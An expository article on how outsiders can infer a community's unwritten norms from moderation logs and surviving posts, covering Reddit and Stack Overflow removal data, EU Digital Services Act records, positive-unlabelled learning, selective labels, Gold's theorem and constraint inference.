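# Inferring a Group's Unwritten Rules from Moderation Records and Surviving Posts

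## How moderation leaves a record, and what the record omits

Online communities such as forums, question-and-answer sites and Reddit's topic boards, called subreddits, rely on moderators, who can remove posts that break the community's rules. On Reddit, most moderators are volunteers, and each subreddit has its own rules in addition to the site's. Communities publish some of their rules but leave others unwritten, and members learn the unwritten ones by watching what happens to their own and other people's posts. An outsider who wants to know these rules, such as a researcher, a new member or a program meant to help moderators, has two sources of evidence, the removed posts that can still be found and the posts that remain.

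Users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site about programming, often post pleasantries in comments, and moderators usually delete them because they regard them as noise on a site for technical knowledge. For *Norm violation in online communities*, Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2020) collected comments posted on 2 December 2019 and checked over the following weeks which had disappeared. The missing comments included thanks, apologies and greetings to new members. A newcomer who read a few hundred old comments to learn how people talk on the site would find corrections, requests for detail and pointers to better answers, but hardly any thanks. She could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the regulars are brusque and that nobody would mind a little more warmth. If she had read the same pages on the evening of 2 December, she would have seen plenty of thanks and wrongly concluded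 that such comments were accepted there.

A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable behaviour in a group, written or not. A written rule is a norm that the community has published. Stack Overflow's published policy is that users should keep the site useful and free of clutter. Someone who has read only that policy would not guess that "Thanks, works perfectly" counts as clutter, but could learn it from deletions. A deletion is an enforcement trace, which is any record that enforcement leaves behind, such as a ban, a moderator's warning or a log entry. A removal log is the set of posts that an observer knows moderators took down, with or without their reasons. Retained content is everything still visible after moderation, including posts that moderators approved, posts they tolerate, and posts that no moderator looked at.

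### The survivorship problem

The newcomer's mistake, treating what remains after selection as a fair sample of what there was, is called the survivorship problem. Its best-known illustration comes from the Second World War. In 1943 Abraham Wald, a statistician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, worked out how to estimate the vulnerability of aircraft by examining only those that had returned. If enemy fire strikes the parts of a plane roughly in proportion to their size, then a part with few holes for its size on the returning planes is one where a hit tends to bring the plane down. That part needs armour more than the parts with the most holes do.

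One of Wald's worked examples has 400 planes setting out and 380 returning: 320 without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Assume that only hits bring planes down and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability q. The 32 planes are then what is left of all those that drew one hit, after a fraction q of them survived; the 20 are what is left of those that drew two, after a fraction q² survived; and so on. Dividing back recovers the planes that were in the line of fire, which must come to 400 − 320 = 80:

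32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of downing a plane. Wald could estimate this without seeing a wreck, but he needed the figure of 400 and some assumption about how the hits were distributed.

Someone looking at a forum from outside seldom knows how many posts people tried to publish, and can't treat removals as random in the way that hits on a bomber's fuselage can be. Moderators choose which posts to remove by the norms the observer is trying to discover, and authors, unlike pilots, can see what gets removed and adapt. A bomber that returned had certainly survived its flight, but a post that is still up may simply not have been seen by a moderator yet. However, an observer can sometimes recover a removed post, because somebody copied it in time or the moderators kept a log, whereas the lost bombers were out of reach.

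### From a thought to a log entry

Moderation records omit the comments that people decide not to post. Someone considering a comment in a subreddit about politics may withhold it because she saw a similar one disappear last week. Or she may have read a reminder from AutoModerator, a program available to every subreddit's moderators, which points people to the rules in many discussions. A norm that everybody obeys therefore produces no removals, and a removal log tends to overstate the importance of norms that people break often.

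If she does submit the comment, a program may check it before any person does. Some platforms check posts before publishing them, as is common in China, and the public never sees the posts they reject. On Reddit, each subreddit's moderators can give AutoModerator a list of words and other conditions for removing posts. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) points out that AutoModerator removes many posts immediately after submission, both from the site and from the interface through which researchers download data. Outsiders often have no time to copy the text.

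Many of the conditions for removal have nothing to do with the text. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) counts the stated reasons for removing posts across several hundred subreddits. The most common reason is that the user had too little karma, Reddit's running score of the votes a user has received (87,123 posts). The next two are that the user was not verified (37,972) and that the account was too new (24,266). Together, these three make up about 62% of the reasons counted. The same text from an account that met these requirements would have stayed up, so an observer who compares removed and retained texts will find no forbidden content to explain these removals. Reddit's administrators, who are the site's own staff, can also hide everything a user writes from everyone else. *To Act or React* (2019) lists this measure, known as a shadow ban, among their powers.

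If a comment passes the filter, moderators can act on it only after somebody sees it. A comment that breaks the rules in a long thread nobody reads any more can therefore become retained content. A reader who objects to a comment can report it, but reports go to the moderators, and the public cannot tell a comment with ten reports from one with none.

Then a moderator judges it, and here the outsider's view is lopsided in a way that is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues obtained the private logs of 126 subreddits, which cover 64 types of action, and sorted the actions by how much effort an outsider would need to detect them. These are some of the daily totals:

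| Action | Can an outsider detect it? | By humans, per day | By bots, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a comment | Easily | 1,477 | 4,508 |
| Remove a post | With some effort | 821 | 2,714 |
| Approve a comment | No | 1,017 | 43 |
| Approve a post | No | 1,159 | 175 |
| Ignore a report | No | 334 | 6 |
| Ban or unban a user | No | 220 | 20 |

Human moderators approved more posts than they removed. An approval is strong evidence that a post is acceptable, because someone with authority looked at it and let it stand. But outsiders can't see approvals, so they can't tell an approved post from one that no moderator reviewed.

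Judgments also change. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied public logs in which different moderators took contradictory actions on about one case in seven. In 93% of the sequences that began with a bot and ended with a human, the bot removed the content and the human then approved it. The visible page shows only the final decision in such a case, whereas a snapshot taken between the two actions would have shown a violation.

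Reddit replaces the text of a removed comment with "[removed]" and the text of a comment deleted by its own author with "[deleted]". A removed post disappears from the subreddit's front page, but anyone with its address can still open what is left of it. The "[removed]" marker does not show whether a moderator or an administrator acted, and its meaning may have changed over the years. *Bottom-up Systems at Scale* (Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) analysed a Reddit archive in which the average subreddit had 0.026 removed comments in 2014 and 197 in 2015. They attribute the increase to AutoModerator, which Reddit built into the site in 2015, allowing moderators to deal with violations they had been missing. That may be part of it, but 0.026 comments in each of 15,797 subreddits is only about 410 removals on all of Reddit in a year, and volunteers had been moderating the site since 2008.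 A change in how Reddit marked removals, or in how the archive stored them, seems a simpler explanation. Under either explanation, a low count from before 2015 is not evidence that a community was permissive.

Finally, the removal goes into the subreddit's moderation log, which only that subreddit's moderators can open. Even there, only 594,000 (16%) of the 3.7 million comments that Alipour and colleagues examined had an interpretable reason, and some of those reasons, such as "removed with 10+ reports", included the trigger but not the norm. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put the whole conversation under review, so those entries are little evidence about the comment's own wording.

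### Copying posts before they disappear

Researchers can get around the placeholder by copying comments as they appear and checking later which are gone. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) used this method to recover 263,657 removed posts and comments from 100 randomly chosen subreddits for 2017 and 2018. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes a larger public collection of 2.8 million removed comments.

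A collection of this kind includes the text of removed posts, which most other records lack. It misses anything a filter removed before the copy was made, and which posts it identifies as removed depends on how long the collector waits before checking again. On ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, hours often pass between a comment and its removal, according to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019). At Stack Overflow, deletions continue for months. Of the comments from the one day that Cheriyan and colleagues followed, about 9.3% had been deleted within a month and 14% within two, and deletions were still going on. A researcher who checked only once, after a week, would have counted as retained many comments that were later deleted.

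A further difficulty with the Stack Overflow study is that commenters can delete their own comments. The 3,221 comments deleted by mid-February 2020 include both those that moderators removed and those that commenters withdrew. Some commenters were surely just tidying up, but others may have acted because a moderator asked them to. Cheriyan and colleagues treat a withdrawal at a moderator's request as a punishment, which seems right, but an outsider can't tell the two kinds of withdrawal apart.

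They also had a second source, a bot that monitors Stack Overflow for abusive language and had flagged 56,382 comments between 2016 and early 2020. The text of deleted comments was gone, leaving only the search pattern that had triggered the bot, typically a swear word, so they could classify only the 19,872 entries that had one. A third of these were personal harassment, a third were swearing, and nearly all the rest were other unwelcoming remarks. None were thank-you comments, because the bot was built to find abuse. Someone working from this record alone would conclude that the site's norms are all about rudeness.

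Reddit posts have become harder to collect. The 2017–2018 collection came through Pushshift, an independent archive whose public interface has since gone offline. Researchers still use saved copies, and Bhattacharya and colleagues worked from one covering 2011 to 2020, but it can't show norms that formed later. To get records of moderators' actions, researchers have to ask the moderators of each subreddit separately, as *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* notes.

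A stream of copied comments also lacks the moderators' reasons for removals. Moderators sometimes give reasons publicly. On ChangeMyView, they usually reply to a removed comment, name the rule it broke and explain how to appeal. They removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018. A reader of such a thread can see that a comment was removed and which rule it broke, but only moderators can still see the comment, and even they can't if its author has deleted it. Srinivasan and colleagues could study these cases because the moderators shared their data. ChangeMyView is unusually well run, and many communities remove content without explanation.

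### Logs that communities publish

A few subreddits make their moderation logs public by inviting u/publicmodlogs, a bot that republishes the log as a feed. The feed reaches back only three months, so a longer record exists only where somebody kept collecting. Alipour and colleagues have five years of logs from 24 subreddits, containing 4.3 million approvals and removals. They ended the dataset at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, in case language models had begun to influence moderation after that.

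In an earlier collection of these feeds, covering 187 subreddits between March and September 2018, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that 78.7% of the enforcement actions were comment removals. There were 376,055 of these, compared with 101,528 link removals and 498 entries of one other type. The monthly share of comment removals stayed between 75% and 82%. This supports using removed comments as a rough gauge of how much enforcement a subreddit does. In the 129 subreddits where they could compare the logged removals with the "[removed]" markers in their archive, the two counts correlated at about 0.80.

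The four-fifths share for comment removals in the 2018 data can't be generalized to all moderation, because those data contain only three types of action and exclude bans and approvals. In the private logs studied by Li and colleagues, which contain 64 types, comment removals were 5,985 of 25,812 daily actions, or 23%. They were 63% of all comment and post removals. The remaining gap between 63% and 80% presumably reflects which communities are in each sample.

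The communities that publish their logs are not typical of Reddit. Li and colleagues took 84 active subreddits from the bot's list and describe them as leaning towards cryptocurrency, sexual content and strong opposition to censorship, with no large subreddit among them. Alipour and colleagues chose 24 for their volume of data, and most of these are political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. Bhattacharya and colleagues list very large subreddits that were absent in 2018, including AskReddit, worldnews, news and politics, and suggest that cryptocurrency and link-sharing groups have a particular incentive to show that their moderation is clean. Moderators who expect an audience may also moderate differently, though nobody seems to have measured this. Asking for private logs only partly solves the problem. Li and colleagues wrote to 400 randomly chosen subreddits, and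 42 agreed.

Lemmy, free software for running Reddit-like forums on independent servers, keeps a public log of removals and bans by default, so communities don't have to volunteer their records. The log includes the moderator's reason if one was given. However, people who choose Lemmy over Reddit are also a self-selected group.

### Platforms' reports to the European Union

By far the largest record of enforcement is a public database required by the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Under the Act, a company that removes or restricts a user's content must send that user a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that online platforms must also send these statements, stripped of personal data, to the database. In 2026 the Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the latest six months, 43% of them for fully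 automated decisions.

The database does not contain the moderated content, which is a large gap for anyone trying to infer norms from it. Each entry has a verdict, a category, the type of restriction and, if the platform chose to be informative, some free text about the facts of the decision. The most common category is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compares the categories with what platforms' terms regulate and finds that the two partly concern different subjects, so a platform acting in good faith might often have to choose "other". The comparison relies on a classifier that agreed only modestly with a single human annotator, and it cannot show how much of the vagueness comes from this mismatch and how much from companies being evasive.

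Even the fields that platforms fill in do not always show whether a removal enforced the platform's own norms or the law. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) examines 25 real statements, each from a different platform, and only five have "no" in the field for whether the content was illegal.

In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) searched 1.58 billion statements in the database for a change in moderation around the June 2024 European Parliament elections. The statements came from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU and covered March to October 2024. They found no significant change, but could not tell whether the platforms did nothing different or the database was not detailed enough to show what they did. Earlier researchers had complained that platforms met the formal requirements while leaving out informative optional details, and that their statements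 did not match their own transparency reports. Concerns about transparency persisted a year after the database launched. The mismatch should be easier to check now, because the European Commission has since given the database and the reports the same categories.

The public also loses access to old statements. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), a statement is searchable for 180 days and downloadable for 540. It then goes into cold storage, and only aggregate statistics remain public, for five years. Researchers studying how a platform's norms shifted over three years would need to have begun downloading statements at the start of that period.

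Some researchers may yet get access to the missing content. Article 40 of the Act lets qualified researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines, and the Commission names it as a possible route to the posts behind the statements. Applications opened on 29 October 2025 (RWTH Aachen, *Online Access Begins*, 2026), and national regulators were starting to assess the first of them in February 2026 (Brandstätter, *EU's platform data-access system enters crucial test phase*, 2026). Only services with more than 45 million users in the EU count as very large, which excludes most independent forums.

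## What removals and retained posts can and cannot determine

Suppose an outsider copied every post before any filter ran and knew exactly which ones moderators later removed. She still could not determine the community's norms from this record, because it would not show which of the remaining posts a moderator had approved and which no moderator had seen.

### The removal formula

Let x stand for everything she knows about a post, such as its wording, its thread and its author. The probability that moderators remove x is the probability that they review it times the probability that they remove it once they have reviewed it:

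P(removed | x) = P(reviewed | x) × P(removed | reviewed, x)

The chance that a post is removed is the chance that it is reviewed, by a moderator or a filter such as AutoModerator, multiplied by the chance that it is removed after review. To learn the norms, an outsider needs the chance of removal after review, because it describes how moderators treat this kind of post when they see it. The chance of review depends on other things, such as how busy the thread is, whether somebody reported the post and how many moderators are awake. A removal log, even combined with a count of everything posted, gives only the overall chance of removal.

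Suppose a forum's moderators remove one in ten posts in which people mention their own blogs. They might review all these posts and remove only those that are nothing but advertising, in which case a newcomer is allowed to mention her blog as long as she is tactful about it. Or they might review only one in ten and remove every one they see, in which case she would be breaking an unwritten rule by mentioning her blog, but would probably get away with it.

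The same ambiguity affects whole topics. Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts about gardening and 10,000 about politics, and moderators remove 200 from each. In gardening, 2% of posts violate a norm and moderators catch all 200. In politics, 20% violate a norm and moderators catch only a tenth of the 2,000. Counting removals would make the topics look equally troublesome, even though all 9,800 remaining gardening posts are acceptable and 1,800 of the 9,800 remaining political posts (18%) are violations. If the forum then recruits more moderators and the detection rate in politics (the share of violations that moderators notice and remove) doubles, removals there rise to 400. A reader of the log could easily mistake this increase for worse behavior.

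The product sets a lower bound on each probability, because neither can exceed one. If moderators remove 30% of the posts of some kind, they must review at least 30% of them and remove at least 30% of those they review. A high removal rate is therefore good evidence of a norm, but a low rate could mean that moderators review few of the posts, remove few of those they review, or both. The outsider can also compare two kinds of post if she has reason to think moderators review both equally often. If they then remove 6% of memes and 2% of photographs, they are three times as likely to remove a meme they review as a photograph they review.

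### Violations in the log and among retained posts

So far we have assumed that every removal was deserved. In practice, moderators and their filters also remove acceptable posts, meaning posts the moderators would restore if they looked again. Suppose people post 100,000 comments, of which 5,000 are violations, a base rate of 5%. Moderators remove 10% of the violations and mistakenly remove 190 of the 95,000 acceptable comments.

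| | Removed | Retained | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Acceptable comments | 190 | 94,810 | 95,000 |
| All comments | 690 | 99,310 | 100,000 |

The log holds 690 items, of which 72% are real violations. An observer who assumes every entry shows something forbidden will be wrong more than a quarter of the time, which is tolerable for finding patterns but not for quoting single cases. Among the retained comments, 4.5% are violations, compared with the 5% there would have been without any moderation. The moderators have hardly changed what the page looks like, and 90% of all violations are still on it.

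The 72% depends on how often people break the rules as well as on how careful the moderators are. If the same moderators, with the same error rates, moderated a community with only 1,000 violations in 100,000 comments, they would remove 100 violations and 198 acceptable comments. Because there were fewer violations to remove, two-thirds of the removals would be mistakes.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

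Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from known positives and a remainder that mixes positives and negatives. If violations are the positives, removed posts are the known ones and retained posts are the remainder. A retained post may therefore follow the rules, or it may be a violation that nobody picked out. Bekker and Davis (2018) survey the field in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* and give medical records as an example. A record lists diagnosed diseases, but a patient without a diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes.

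Most methods deal with this by assuming that the labelled positives are "selected completely at random" from all positives. On a forum, this would mean that moderators catch each violation with the same probability c, the detection rate, whatever it says and wherever it appears. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that a simple correction is enough under this assumption.

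Begin by training an ordinary classifier to tell removed posts from retained ones, as if every retained post were acceptable. Its output estimates P(removed | x), the probability that moderators remove a post like x. As an estimate of the probability that x is a violation this is too low, because the training data present all the missed violations as acceptable. But if moderators remove only violations, then a removal requires both that the post is a violation and that they catch it:

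P(removed | x) = P(violation | x) × c

Dividing by c gives the correction:

P(violation | x) = P(removed | x) / c

If moderators catch a tenth of all violations and remove 6% of the comments that resemble x, then 60% of such comments are violations. Dividing by the catch rate c doesn't change the order of the posts, because c is constant, so a moderator who only wants to rank posts by how suspicious they are can skip this step.

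The same reasoning gives the probability that a retained comment is a missed violation. Of 100 comments like x, 60 are violations, moderators remove 6, and 54 of the remaining 94 (57%) are violations they missed. Elkan and Noto use this probability to train a second classifier, entering each unlabelled example twice. A retained comment like x is entered as a violation with weight 0.57 and as acceptable with weight 0.43.

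They tested both methods on protein records, using 2,453 from a specialised database as the known positives and 4,906 from a general one as the remainder. They knew from earlier work that 348 records in the remainder also belonged in the specialised database. A classifier trained on the true labels was right 96.0% of the time. Dividing by c gave 95.0%, and the weighted version gave 95.7%. The results are good, but conditions were much easier than on a forum. The known positives were 88% of all the positives, compared with 10% in the 100,000-comment example, and the method assumes that no label is wrong.

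### Why the base rate stays unknown

The correction requires a value for c, the detection rate, but the removal data do not provide one. Bekker and Davis explain that a missing label can result from either a low base rate or a low detection rate. If every post's probability of being a violation were halved and the detection rate doubled, the expected number of removals would stay the same.

In the following invented forum, an outsider knows how often people post each kind of comment and how often moderators remove it. The last three columns give the share of comments that are violations under three assumptions about the detection rate.

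| Kind of comment | Share of all comments | Removed | Violations if c = 8% | Violations if c = 16% | Violations if c = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 10% | 8% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Sarcasm about a member | 30% | 2% | 25% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Everything else | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All comments | 100% | 1.4% | 17.5% | 8.75% | 1.75% |

All three columns fit the removals perfectly, but they describe different norms. If c is 8%, the forum forbids insults and its moderators miss most of them. If c is 80%, the forum allows nine in ten insults and its moderators catch most of the rest. The data rule out only values of c below 8%, since moderators can't remove a larger share than c of any kind of comment.

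Elkan and Noto nevertheless estimate c, and from it the base rate, by averaging the classifier's output over labelled positives held back from training. Their proof that this works relies on every labelled example being certain to be positive given its features, which is true only if no acceptable post looks like a violation. In the invented forum, the average over removed comments is 5.4%, because many of them are sarcastic remarks, and moderators remove only 2% of such remarks. That is below the minimum detection rate of 8%, and it implies a base rate of 26%, which is higher than the data allow. When acceptable and forbidden posts overlap, this method underestimates c and overestimates the base rate. They often overlap on forums, since the same sentence can be banter between friends or harassment of a stranger.

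Other assumptions would also determine the detection rate. Bekker and Davis list several, the strongest being that positives and negatives do not overlap at all. A weaker one is that some recognisable group of posts consists entirely of violations. If every link to a certain scam site is a violation, and moderators remove 70% of the posts containing one, then 70% is the detection rate for scam links. But it is the detection rate for insults only if moderators catch insults just as often.

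What a researcher can determine also depends on how they gathered the posts. Someone who copies a forum's whole stream of comments knows what fraction moderators removed. Someone who combines a public collection of removed comments with a separate sample of ordinary ones does not know even that fraction, and Elkan and Noto cite a proof that the base rate cannot be recovered in this case.

### Why moderators do not select at random

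The assumption of random selection describes moderation poorly. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) observe in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that in most data of this kind the labelled positives are a biased selection, for instance because they are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Moderators' word filters catch swearing but miss politely expressed contempt. Moderators also see posts that somebody reported, and people report what offends them more readily than what only breaks a convention. Moderators also catch more in widely read threads.

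Bias in moderation does limited damage if moderators miss a violation more often the more it resembles an acceptable post, and nothing else affects what they miss. Bekker and Davis show that ranking posts by their removal probability then still orders them correctly by how likely they are to break a rule, although the probabilities are wrong. Diagnosis records have the same bias when doctors overlook a disease mainly in patients with few symptoms.

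When moderators rely on word filters and reports, the kind of comment they remove most often can differ from the kind that most often breaks a norm. Suppose 40% of comments with a certain swear word are violations, and moderators catch 90% of those violations. Suppose also that 80% of veiled threats are violations, but moderators catch only 10% of them. They would remove 36% of the comments with the swear word and 8% of the veiled threats. A classifier trained on these removals would rank comments with the swear word far above veiled threats, even though the threats are twice as likely to break a norm.

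The remedy is to divide by a separate detection rate for each kind of post, called a propensity score. Here 36% divided by 0.9 gives 40%, and 8% divided by 0.1 gives 80%. Researchers can learn an unbiased classifier this way if they understand how the labelling came about; otherwise they need further assumptions. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for a bias of unknown form still improved their classifiers, and *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* proposes a less restrictive assumption than earlier methods needed, but both approaches still require some assumptions. The outsider still faces the original difficulty, because the propensity score depends on the chance of review, which she can't see.

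Wrongful removals cause a further error by inflating the estimated base rate. In the example of the 100,000 comments, moderators removed 0.69% of everything. Dividing by the true detection rate of 10% gives a base rate of 6.9%, but the true rate was 5%. The extra 1.9 points come from the 190 acceptable comments that moderators removed, because the division counts each one as ten violations. The estimate could be much further off if an observer also counts removals for low karma or a new account.

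### Selective labels

A related problem arises when a decision hides an outcome. A judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released, so court records contain outcomes only for released defendants. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on such records estimates the risk among people whom judges chose to release, which may differ greatly from the risk among all defendants. A standard correction gives more weight to released defendants of a kind that judges seldom release, but it cannot correct for defendants whom no judge releases, because the records contain no outcomes for them.

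A judge's decision is at best a forecast of whether a defendant would reoffend, which is a fact about the defendant, but a moderator's decision is itself evidence of an unwritten norm. Such a norm exists largely in how a community responds to posts, and the moderator's decision is one of those responses. Removing a post therefore doesn't prevent anyone from finding out whether it broke the norm. How far moderators represent the rest of the community is a separate question. With a retained post, however, an outsider can't tell whether moderators made a decision at all.

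One remedy for selective labels can go wrong on a forum. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose that where experts almost always decide the same way, a model should treat their decision as the missing outcome. They tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where nobody learns what would have happened in the cases that call workers screen out. If a model gave a case less than a 5% chance of being investigated, they recorded it as one that would not have led to the child's removal from home. This is reasonable if a trained person listened to every call. On a forum, moderators may leave a certain kind of post alone because they always approve it or because they never see it, and the same procedure would record both as permitted.

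Hospital data have almost the same structure as a removal log. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study records that count a patient as ill only if she has the disease and a doctor tested her for it, so untested patients appear healthy. If doctors test women less often for heart disease, a model trained on the records underestimates women's risk and may recommend even fewer tests for them. Likewise, if moderators neglect one section of a forum, that section will appear to have laxer norms.

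However, hospitals record who had a test, so Chang and Wiens can train a model on the tested patients alone, then use it to assign provisional labels to the rest. The closest equivalent on a forum is the list of approvals, which only moderators have. In the private logs that Li and colleagues obtained, human moderators removed 59% of the comments that they either removed or approved. This figure estimates the chance that a comment is removed once reviewed, which outsiders can't calculate. It applies to comments that had come to a moderator's attention, probably through a report or a filter, and would be far too high for comments in general.

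The gap also affects anyone who tests a program against past decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data that the old one produced. If a program flags one of the 4,500 missed violations in the earlier example, the flag counts as an error because the record lists the comment as retained.

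### Gold's theorem

An outsider with no record of removals sees only the posts the community left up. Linguists have long debated a similar problem, because children seem to learn their language mostly from correct sentences, with little reliable information about which sentences are wrong. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that for many sets of possible languages, no method can always identify the right language from correct sentences alone.

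Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the argument in general terms. A language is a set of sentences. The learner receives these sentences one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and eventually sees every one. After each sentence, she guesses which language they come from. She succeeds if, from some point on, her guess is right and never changes. To learn a set of languages, she must succeed for every language in the set, whatever order its sentences arrive in.

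The theorem concerns sets that contain an endless chain of ever larger languages and one language that includes them all. A forum's possible norms can form such a set. Suppose the community either limits the links in a post to some whole number, one or higher, or sets no limit. Each limit permits everything a lower limit permits and more, and having no limit permits everything that any of the limits permits.

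Posts can be chosen to mislead any learner. Suppose she sees posts with at most one link until she settles on a limit of one, then also sees posts with two links until she settles on two, then posts with three, and so on. If she raises her estimate every time, she never stops changing her mind. The posts she sees are what a forum without a limit would produce, so she fails to learn that forum's norm. If she stops raising her estimate at some stage, she can be shown only posts up to the current limit from then on. She never settles on that limit, so she fails to learn the norm of a forum that has it. This is true however clever she is and however much she remembers.

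The difficulty, as Johnson stresses, comes from the relation between the candidate rules, not from how complicated any one of them is. If the observer knew that there was some limit, she could always guess the highest number of links seen so far and would eventually be right. She can't solve the problem this way when "no limit" is also possible. If she wrongly guesses "no limit", "the sample will never tell you you're wrong", in Gold's words, which *Identification of Probabilities* (Vitányi and Chater, 2017) repeats.

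Retained posts are less reliable than Gold's examples because they include violations that moderators missed, whereas his learner receives only correct sentences. A single overlooked post with forty links would raise the cautious learner's guess to forty, and no later post could lower it.

Removals can contradict a guess that is too permissive. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* reports Gold's finding that learners can identify regular and context-free languages, two standard classes in the theory of grammar, from examples marked as correct or incorrect, but not from correct examples alone. One removed post with six links refutes the guess that posts may contain any number of links, if moderators removed it for its links and were right to do so.

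### Absence as indirect evidence

A common reply to Gold is that learners can also notice what they don't hear. Noam Chomsky suggested in 1981 that a learner might rule out a structure if it doesn't appear where she would expect it, which linguists call indirect negative evidence. Clark and Lappin (2009), in *Another look at indirect negative evidence*, use the example of a child who has heard thousands of sentences such as "I am hungry" and "He is hungry" but never "He am hungry". In their account, the child first infers that "He am" must be improbable because she has never heard it, then that it must be ungrammatical because it is so much less probable than the very similar "He is".

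Johnson objects that Gold's theorem still holds, because the proof covers every learner, including one who pays attention to absences. He is right, but he also thinks the theorem has little bearing on real children, because it requires success on every possible sequence of sentences, including those arranged to mislead the learner. He compares it to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that doesn't matter when people use calculators.

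Learners can do much better when the source of examples is less adversarial. Vitányi and Chater assume that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution that a computer could in principle generate. They prove that, given enough examples, a learner can identify that distribution exactly with probability one. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) reviews proofs that a learner has enough data if she prefers the simplest encoding of what she hears. Regier and Gahl (2004) showed that a simple statistical learner could use the absence of certain patterns to acquire a piece of grammar that others had argued must be innate.

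For a forum, these results concern the distribution of retained posts. An outsider who reads enough of them can learn precisely how often each kind of post appears, including violations that moderators missed. She still has to infer what is forbidden from what is rare. Clark and Lappin show that this is the harder step even for language, since long or unusual sentences can be rare but grammatical, and children hear some ungrammatical ones. They argue that a learner can succeed only if two different languages never produce the same distribution of sentences. Forum norms don't meet that condition, because the forum that tolerates most mentions of members' blogs can have the same pages as the forum that forbids every mention but reviews only one in ten.

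The outsider can learn more from the absence of a kind of post if she knows how often people would post it if they were free to. Suppose that on similar forums without a limit on links, one post in a thousand has more than five. If she reads 5,000 posts here and finds none, the probability of that happening by chance is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%, so something is probably holding such posts back. If only one post in 100,000 has that many links elsewhere, she would find none here 95% of the time even without a limit, so she can infer almost nothing from their absence. For "He am", she can use the frequency of "He is" as the comparison. For thanks on Stack Overflow, she could use another question-and-answer site, or the same comments as they stood on the evening people wrote them.

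The absence of a kind of post is also a poor guide to norms that moderators enforce weakly and members often break. When moderators catch a tenth of the violations, as in the example of the 100,000 comments, violations make up nearly as large a share of retained posts as of submitted ones. They are noticeably absent only where a filter or a very diligent moderator catches almost everything, or where members comply voluntarily. If members comply, the main evidence of a norm is what they don't post. In constraint inference, researchers use this evidence by asking what people would have gained from doing the things they never do.

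## Inferring rules from retained posts

A member of a busy forum could advertise her shop to thousands of readers for free. If hardly anyone does this, a reader may suspect a rule against it, because she assumes that members would gain from advertising. Robotics researchers have worked out this kind of reasoning in detail because they want machines to learn constraints by watching people who already know them.

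### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the program's designer assigns to each situation or action. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the problem for control systems in 1964, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it into reinforcement learning in 2000.

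Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, as Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out. If the reward is zero for everything, for instance, any behaviour at all is as good as any other. They build on a method from 2008 by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, which narrows the choice by assuming that people usually, but not always, do what is best for them. Let ξ be a course of action, such as a route across a room, and R(ξ) the total reward it brings. Then

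P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over every course of action open to the person, so that the probabilities add up to one. A route worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

Rewards are a clumsy way to express prohibitions. Someone who always walks around a flower bed may dislike trampling flowers, or there may be a fence. A reward can represent the fence only as an enormous penalty. Constraint inference instead assumes a simple, known reward, such as crossing the garden quickly, and uses the detours to infer where the person may not go.

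### Finding the constraint that best explains an absence

Scobee and Sastry begin with a nominal model, which describes what people could do and what they want, without the constraints. Their example is a general model of cars that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h. On a particular road, a speed limit prohibits cars from exceeding 100 km/h, and a particular car's engine may limit its acceleration. The method treats both as constraints and cannot distinguish between them. On a forum, it would likewise fail to distinguish a norm against long posts from a length limit in the software.

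Adding a constraint rules out every course of action that breaks it. The remaining ones keep their relative chances but now share all the probability, so each becomes more likely. If the nominal model gives a total probability p to the behaviour that the constraint rules out, then N observations that all respect the constraint become more likely by a factor of

(1 / (1 − p))^N

If even one observation breaks a constraint, the joint probability of all the observations under that constraint is zero. The best constraint therefore rules out as much otherwise likely behaviour as possible without ruling out anything people did.

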